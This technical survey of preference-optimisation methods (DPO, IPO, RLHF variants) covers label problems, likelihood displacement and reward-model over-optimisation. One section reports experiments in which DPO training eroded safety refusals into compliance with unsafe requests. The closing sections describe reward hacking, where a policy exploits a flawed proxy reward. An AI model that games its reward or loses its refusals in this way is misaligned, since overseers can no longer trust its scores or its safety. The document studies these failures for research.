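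The three-response experiments probably exaggerate how fast DPO reaches the extreme. Azar and colleagues used Adam, which divides the gradient by its recent size, so its steps shrink much less than the gradient does. Adam is also standard for language models, but there each step combines a well-fitted pair's small gradient with much larger ones from other pairs.

Developers can compensate for one-sided labels by raising β, but this can bias the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses an example in which DPO overfits unless β is large enough to cause this bias. The paper's method, χPO, uses a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence and avoids over-optimisation with a smaller β.

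### Underfitted reward models

In theory, RLHF is just as vulnerable to one-sided labels as DPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF does better in practice because developers don't fit the reward model completely. The best fit would have infinite reward gaps, but regularisation and early stopping keep them finite. The KL penalty in the second stage then works as intended, and β controls how far the policy moves.

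Developers usually stop training for a different reason. A reward model's predictions on new pairs start to get worse after about one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues show why stopping then also keeps rare comparisons from distorting the rewards. If all rewards start out equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their three-response example, the first response would have about 460 more wins than losses. The third is compared only once, so it could have at most one more win than losses and can't get the highest reward.

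DPO developers can stop early too, but the stopping point controls both how well the policy fits the labels and how far it moves from the reference model. In RLHF, developers can choose the reward model that best predicts new labels, then set β separately.

### Softer labels

Label smoothing, which Xie and colleagues tried on reward models, removes the infinite optimum. If each label is wrong with probability ε and the margin is d, the DPO loss for a pair becomes

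−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2, so the change in log-odds is 2.2/β and β again controls its size. IPO's target margin of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.38, which means assuming that labels are wrong much more often. The same β therefore restrains the policy more in IPO than in DPO with typical smoothing.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) compares label smoothing with a loss that corrects for flipped labels:

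[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

If raters flip each label with probability ε, this loss, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on the unflipped labels. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, training with this loss gave significantly higher win rates than ordinary DPO or label smoothing.

However, this correction makes the problem of infinite gaps worse. Its gradient weight on a pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 for ε = 0.1, so the margin keeps growing at a steady rate. A method's success in correcting for wrong labels therefore doesn't show that it limits the margin. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which also found that flipped labels harm DPO, instead adjusts how much each pair counts in training.

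Zhu and colleagues' method, Iterative Data Smoothing, softens each label by a different amount. After every pass through the data, it moves each label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction. If a pair appears often, the rewards fit its labels before the labels move far. The label of a rare pair drifts towards 50% before the rewards change much, so a single surprising result has little effect.

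They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Smaller reward models trained in the usual way began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while those trained with smoothing kept improving. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to lose quality, as measured by the larger model, within a few thousand steps, while the quality of those trained with smoothing continued to rise.

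### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues make the finite reward gaps of RLHF part of a DPO-style method. They first train a reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit rewards have the same gaps. The loss for two responses is

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h(y₁, y₂)]²

The target for h is the reward gap divided by β, so it differs from pair to pair. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same gap. A reward model's scores are always finite, so the targets are too, although their size still depends on when the reward model's training stops. The second stage needs no labels, so developers can use as many new pairs of responses as they want.

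The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with all pairs labelled by a separate reward model that served as the source of true preferences. To simulate data with a misleading pattern, they built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the full dataset, the longer summary won 61% of the time.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation produced better summaries than DPO or IPO. In those cases, the best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length patterns. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. The comparison was fair to DPO because the team tried values of β from 0.01 to 100.

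On dialogue data without an artificial bias, the distilled policy had a small advantage over DPO. A Gemini model preferred the distilled policy's answers to those of the SFT model 65.6% of the time, or 65.8% with the ensemble, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

The benefit probably comes more from the quality of the targets than from avoiding infinite gaps. Fisch and colleagues also added a forward KL penalty to ordinary DPO, which gives it a finite optimum without a reward model. This version did no better than the distilled ones.

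Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use an ensemble of policies instead of reward models. They train each policy on a separate part of the data, so a single misleading label directly affects only one policy. They then combine the policies to favour responses on which the policies agree.

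### Different targets for easy and hard pairs

IPO's loss has the same target for every pair, whether 51% or 99% of raters would choose the winner. That target, a margin of 0.5, corresponds to a 62% preference, so it exaggerates the preference in closer pairs and understates it in easier ones. Rho (2025) objects in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that treating every pair alike can be too conservative, particularly on the more informative pairs.

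Fisch and colleagues note another odd consequence of the fixed target. If the labels show A beating B and B beating C, IPO's best policy separates A from C by 1/β. Adding a label that A beats C supports the same ranking but reduces the separation to 2/(3β). The smaller separation is correct for IPO's objective, because A's win rate of 0.83 exceeds C's rate of 0.17 by about 2/3. The first dataset gives the larger one because it never compares A with C, whereas IPO's derivation assumes independent draws, which would eventually include every pair.

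Some methods adapt to how difficult the pairs are. β-DPO raises β for batches in which the policy already separates the responses widely, and lowers it for the others. Rho criticises it for applying one β to a batch that mixes easy and hard pairs, and notes that the formula can make β negative. Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) instead trains a reward model to estimate the reward gap for each pair, then multiplies that pair's DPO loss by a weight that is larger for close pairs and smaller for easy ones.

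Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5 7B and a language model as the judge. The table gives its net win rate, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, over a range of sampling temperatures:

| Opponent | MADPO's net win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 65 to 68 points |
| DPO | 31 to 35 points |
| β-DPO | 2 to 11 points |

These results don't show that MADPO solves the problem of one-sided labels. MADPO's weights change which margin minimises the loss if a pair has labels in both directions. If there is only one label, multiplying its loss by a positive number still leaves the minimum at an infinite margin and only changes how quickly training approaches it. Rho's search also covered only three values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, so the other methods might have done better with a larger β.

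Rho's tests of the separate parts also suggest that most of the gain came from increasing the weight of close pairs. Against the original Qwen model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. Reducing the weight of easy pairs raised this to between 48 and 52, while increasing the weight of close pairs raised it to between 80 and 83. Once close pairs had extra weight, reducing the weight of easy ones helped only when the model always chose the most probable next token, where it added 5 points.

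## What the pairs leave unconstrained

A finite target such as IPO's limits how far training separates two responses, but it does not fix how likely either response is. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Any probability that the two responses lose goes to other responses, including ones that nobody compared.

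### The same margin from different policies

In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Two very different policies produce the same loss:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −35 | −43 | +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Second | −42 | −50 | −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

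The first policy multiplies the chosen response's probability under the reference model by about 150, while the second divides it by about 7.4. Dividing the first policy's probabilities for both responses by about 1,100 (e⁷) gives the second policy's probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* states the general rule that multiplying both probabilities by the same number adds the same amount to both log-ratios, which cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other.

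A log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so lowering the probability of this one response frees almost no probability for other responses. The fall matters because responses share parameters, and a change that makes one wording less likely tends to make similar answers less likely too. Together, those answers can hold much of the policy's probability.

### Where the probability can go

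*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and no label mentions y₃. The loss is lowest when the margin between y₁ and y₂ is zero. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probabilities, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimise the loss. The second is strictly a limit, because the log-ratios are undefined at zero, but a policy can come as close to it as we like.

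Suppose the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10:

| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 | 2.16 |

An explicit KL penalty would favour the first row. The DPO loss is the same in every row at any β.

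The changes in log-probability since the start of training, for every possible response to every prompt, form one very long vector. The loss depends on this vector only through the difference between two entries for each preference pair. There are far more possible responses than pairs, so many adjustments to the vector leave every difference the same. These adjustments form the null space of the matrix whose rows compute the differences, one row for each pair.

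If a policy minimises the loss, it still does so after lowering the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount and moving the freed probability to responses outside the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds however the policy divides the freed probability among those responses.

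Rafailov and his co-authors require a null-space change that affects only compared responses, and they call this the harder condition to satisfy. Lowering all the compared responses to a prompt equally always satisfies it, so the contradictory labels they offer as a way to satisfy it aren't needed for that. In the three-response example, the contradiction instead gives the loss a finite minimum.

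The same team showed that training can reach such solutions. They built a small tree in which a policy chooses among three actions at each step, trained a recurrent network to imitate one path, and then trained it on a single preference for that path over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data and made both compared paths less likely.

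### Coverage and the equivalence with RLHF

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy for a given reward, but the labels may be compatible with many rewards. In the example, each possible reward for y₃ leads to a different best policy, and all of these policies have the same DPO loss.

These labels don't constrain a reward model's score for y₃ either. The reward model still gives y₃ some finite score, and RLHF weighs that score against a KL penalty that it measures on the policy's own responses. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, the best policy's KL from the reference model cannot exceed R/β, because beyond that the penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. DPO has no such limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a DPO policy can have an infinite KL from the reference model when the data cover only some responses. They assume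 bounded rewards, so the result does not depend on the infinite reward gaps that come from one-sided labels.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy. Global coverage means that, for some finite number C, no possible policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the data distribution does. RLHF needs this bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the policy there.

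If the data came from the reference model, global coverage technically holds for any real language model, because no response has a probability of exactly zero. But one possible policy produces the 200-token response from earlier every time. The reference model gives that response a log-probability of −100, so C must be at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. In the bounds that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports, the number of comparisons needed grows with constants of this kind, so the guarantee for DPO has no practical value.

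The weaker condition is also hard to meet. A policy only one nat from the reference model can give, 10% of the time, a response that the reference model gives about 22,000 times less often. The reward model's training data may have included nothing like that response. RLHF therefore better guarantees that the policy stays near the reference model, but its reward model can still be wrong about the responses such a policy gives.

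### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses during training meant to favour them. The null-space argument shows that the loss allows this, but not why gradient descent would cause it. If every response had its own parameter, as in the three-response experiments with IPO, a small step on a single pair would always make the chosen response more likely.

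Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one gradient step on a single pair. As expected, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they instead took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities between responses, which let the update for one pair change the probabilities of responses in another.

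One pair can be enough, though. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave models a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether they agreed with it. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
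|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

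The preferred answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. The largest fall was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. The dangerous cases were those where the two answers meant nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to the opposite answer. Results were similar without the initial supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. The experiment shows that displacement can happen without any of the causes proposed earlier, which were small models, interactions between training examples, long responses and supervised fine-tuning.

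### Why similar answers cause it

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's last layer. That layer stores a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal vector at the current position. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

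Here is an illustration with invented vectors of two numbers, where the first number measures agreement. "Never" is more negative than "No", so "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement. Adding this difference to the internal vector has the following effect:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 90% | 10.8% |
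| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (3, 1) | +4 | 5% | 89.1% |

The log-odds of "No" against "Never" have risen by 2, as the label requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, the internal vectors at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues compute the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score by summing these vectors along each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

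To test the score, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

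### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests and sampled two responses per request from each. A judge model marked the refusals, and refusals won over other answers. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner. DPO training on these pairs made the models refuse less often:

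| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training requests, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new ones. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most labels recorded a preference between two refusals. Such labels favour neither more refusals nor fewer, and nothing else in the objective favoured compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

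The researchers fixed the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement. The experiment is a strong demonstration of harm in a narrow setting. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

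### How common and how persistent the falls are

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on test data, so the effect is not limited to training pairs. They point to how similar the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair can be. In one pair, the chosen answer differs from the rejected one mainly by calling Dan "the protagonist". In Llama 3 8B, the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities had a positive inner product for 71.4% of test pairs, so a small gradient step to lower the rejected response's log-probability would also lower the chosen one's.

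Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, followed individual chosen responses over four passes through the data. They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with DPO and with SquaredPO, a variant that replaces the KL divergence. Among the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, they counted those that kept falling in every later pass:

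| Model and data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Reddit summaries | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 35.57% | 1.64% |

In the first setting, a fall almost never reversed once it had begun. The second row shows that DPO does not always behave this way. SquaredPO made falls less persistent in both settings.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a fall in the probability of both responses from squeezing, in which probability gathers on outputs that were already likely. It also describes how training can disproportionately suppress responses that were already unlikely. These patterns can accompany the same improvement in the margin, so developers who monitor only the margin would miss them.

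### When a fall is expected

A chosen response was preferred to only one alternative, so the best policy may make it less likely. Under π*, a response's probability rises only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the best policy at β = 0.1 cuts the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.0001. If the dataset contained only the pair "B beats A", a policy moving towards this optimum would show likelihood displacement, but it would be improving because the probability goes to C, the response with the highest reward.

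Song and colleagues argue that when the data contain only mediocre responses, a model that can generalise from the comparisons to better answers outside the data has to take probability from both responses in a pair. They also show that a policy without this ability can wrongly raise the probability of poor responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give another reason. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before running DPO, so these responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over samples from π_ref is minus the forward KL, so it is never positive. In the first KL example, the policy moved from 50% for each of two responses to 90% and 10%. The log-probability of one rose by 0.59 and that of the other fell by 1.61, so the average log-probability over the reference model's samples fell by 0.51.

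On this account, any change to the policy must make the average chosen response less likely. This holds exactly only if the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's samples, which they don't when labels favour a recognisable kind of response. But the account fits the team's measurements, in which win rates rose at first as chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later.

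The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. Harm depends on whether the responses that gain probability are better or worse than those that lose it, and developers cannot determine this from the log-probabilities of the training pairs. They have to sample responses from the policy and judge their quality.

### Adding a supervised term

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, −α log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, with weight α. The total loss then rises if the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor. Several proposals from 2024 used this term, including the one in the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, it prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals further.

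The supervised term does not penalise moving away from the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the two parts of the gradient that raise the probability of the chosen response. DPO contributes β · σ(−d), where d is the margin, and the supervised term contributes α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO's contribution starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, so the supervised term's is always much larger.

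To see the effect, they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. With the supervised term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference model. Plain DPO also moved the policy far from the reference, but the probability of the chosen responses fell. In a simplified analysis of the loss, α = 0.1 was too weak to change DPO's behaviour and α = 10 led to extreme results, so α needs careful tuning.

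*Preference as Reward* replaces the KL penalty with a supervised term on the data that trained the reference model. The term covers more than the chosen responses and does not require keeping the reference model in memory. It works like a forward KL penalty and restrains new responses just as weakly.

### Changing the weight of each response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the margin becomes

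r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − λ · max(0, −r̂(x, y_w))

In the opening example, the second policy gives the chosen response an implicit reward of −0.2. With λ = 5, the penalty reduces that policy's margin from 1.0 to 0, while the first policy keeps its margin of 1.0. However, lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another 10 nats would restore the margin. The penalty also adds no incentive to raise the chosen response above its starting probability. In a test with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive left the probability of one chosen response almost unchanged and allowed probability to shift to responses outside the data.

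Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss. It replaces π(y_l|x) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering π(y_l|x) adds at most 0.69 nats to the difference in log-ratios between the two responses. A margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1 requires a difference of 10 nats, so at least 9.3 must come from making the chosen response more likely.

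For a single pair, Bounded-DPO also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability, provided that the loss never rises. But with a one-sided label, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 100%. If that response has a reference log-probability of −40, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of 40 nats from the reference model. Bounded-DPO controls where the probability goes but does not solve the problem of infinite reward gaps.

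The table compares these methods on IFEval, a test of instruction-following with 541 prompts, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO ranked first each time, but Cho and colleagues ran each setting once, and chance can produce differences of about two points on a test the size of IFEval.

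DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1. If both responses' probabilities fall by the same factor, the margin then shrinks slightly instead of staying the same. With f above 1, the same fall would raise the margin, which probably explains why a run with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text. A smaller f keeps chosen responses more likely, but the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

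DPO-Shift also provides evidence that the probability of chosen responses is a weak guide to quality. With f = 0.95, the policy's perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of 1.4 nats per token. But this setting did no better than DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers out of ten. With Llama 3 8B it scored 6.44 and DPO scored 6.51, while with Qwen2 7B both scored 6.88. Across both models, 10 of the 32 settings that Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried beat DPO. Llama's best score was 6.74, at f = 0.9.

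### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(t), where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. For other choices, the derivation of DPO still works if f′(t) goes to −∞ as t approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response nonzero probability. The implicit reward is then β · f′(t), up to a constant. Pipano and colleagues show that f need not be convex, although earlier work had assumed it was.

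They also prove that the same loss follows from a defective objective, whose penalty sums f over only the responses in the dataset. Under the KL, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37, where it is negative. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as the compared ones, the best policy for this objective cuts every compared response to 37% of its reference probability or less. To avoid this, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above.

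| Method | f(t) | Implicit reward | Minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | β log t | t = 0.37 |
| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | β(t + log t) | t = 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | β(log t)/t | t = 1 |

The chi-squared term in χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, mostly affects responses that become much more likely than under the reference model. At β = 0.1, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 from its value at t = 1 makes the response 22,000 times as likely under DPO, but only about 9 times as likely under χPO. For responses that become less likely, χPO is close to DPO, and the second policy from the opening example would have a margin of 1.01 instead of 1.0.

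SquaredPO changes the treatment of falling responses. It is equivalent to DPO with a separate β/t for each response, so the effective β grows as a response becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 preferred each method's Reddit summaries to those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
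| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model. It was stable partly because it regularises more strongly at the same β. At the experiment's β of 0.01, DPO needs a shift of 100 nats to reach a margin of 1, whereas SquaredPO can reach it by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 3.4 nats. DPO might also have been stable with a larger β, which the experiment did not test. The probability of chosen responses still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. The team acknowledges that having the minimum of f at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement but has not been proved sufficient.

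### Fresh samples and fresh pairs

All these losses use stored responses, so none of them directly measures what else the policy might say. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds the missing measurement:

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The DPO part of HyPO's loss uses the stored pairs, and the KL part uses responses that the policy generates during training. The generated responses need no labels or reward model, although generating them takes time. In the example with y₃, any λ above zero makes the reference model's probabilities the unique best solution. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and a lower KL from the reference model. It also did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

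The KL term keeps the policy from moving onto unseen responses without a reason, but it does not measure whether those responses are good, which requires new comparisons. If y₃ becomes common, a developer who samples new pairs from the policy will soon collect some that contain it, and training on their labels will then raise or lower its probability. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating this in rounds, with the latest policy as both the source of new pairs and the new reference model. The large gains that Lanchantin and colleagues got from updating the copy of the model that generates the responses fit this explanation. As with the resets in RLHF, replacing the reference model each round lets the policy move further from the original one.

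Sampling response pairs from the model once, before training, is not enough. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the same models that DPO then trained, and refusals still collapsed. Sampling again during training could have caught the shift to harmful answers, since those answers would have appeared in the new pairs and been ranked below refusals. Pairs of near-identical responses would still be a problem in each round.

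*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs can still be informative even if they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss. It counts a change to the model as favourable if the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is stricter than requiring only that the gap between them widen.

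## Measured over-optimisation and the KL budget

Over-optimisation means that further training raises a policy's fitted score while the true quality of its responses falls. It can have two causes. The reward model may overfit the labels and so score even familiar kinds of response inaccurately. Or it may be accurate only on familiar kinds, and the policy learns to produce unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. Finding when quality starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during training, which would take a huge number of human labels. Most studies therefore replace the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treat its scores as the true quality.

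### How true reward changes with KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for this work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

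The two optimisation methods were PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, but keeping only the top-scoring of n responses still changes the distribution of outputs. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

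Best-of-n: R = d(α − β′d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β′ log d)

Here α and β′ are fitted constants, and β′ is unrelated to the KL penalty β. The square root comes from the formula for π*. When β is large, multiplying each response's probability by e^(r/β) raises the average reward by about σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. The resulting KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives a gain of σ√(2 · KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. This also explains the square-root pattern observed at Anthropic that Korbak and colleagues could not account for.

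The second term in each curve makes it fall. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β′ − 1). If α were 1 and β′ were 0.4, it would peak at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8 and return to zero gain at 148 nats. For any values of the constants, the reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL of its peak, and the best-of-n curve does so at four times.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It was the best of several they tried, and it can't be right for very small changes to the policy because its slope at zero is infinite.

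Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy, but β′ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which makes the gold score peak at a larger KL and a higher value. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

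PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in gold score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for another.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then the true reward rises half as much as the proxy's score, however large the increase, so it never falls.

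Gao and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may favour length even where it no longer helps. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

One of the paper's sample questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Individual questions don't follow the average curve closely, though. With 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that scored slightly higher on the gold model than "A sponge" did.

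Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the effect depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours. An error that is the same for every response, for example, does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point, which can be a peak or a trough, as n grows in best-of-n sampling.

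Newer models show similar failures. *APLOT* (2025) used a 27-billion-parameter gold model to score responses from Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. With the 7B model, several standard reward models stopped improving the gold score, or lowered it, once the KL passed 2 nats, roughly the KL of best-of-19 sampling. This was a hard test because the 300 prompts were deliberately unlike the training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model on small Gemma models. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its selected responses the highest scores, but those responses received the lowest scores from the gold model.

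### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, it raised the proxy's score at a given KL but did not change the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, which developers could also have achieved by stopping training earlier.

The authors warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the original model. That indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but the authors do not know why.

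If the penalty acts like early stopping, it should help whenever training would otherwise go past the peak. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports such a case. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did capping the reward.

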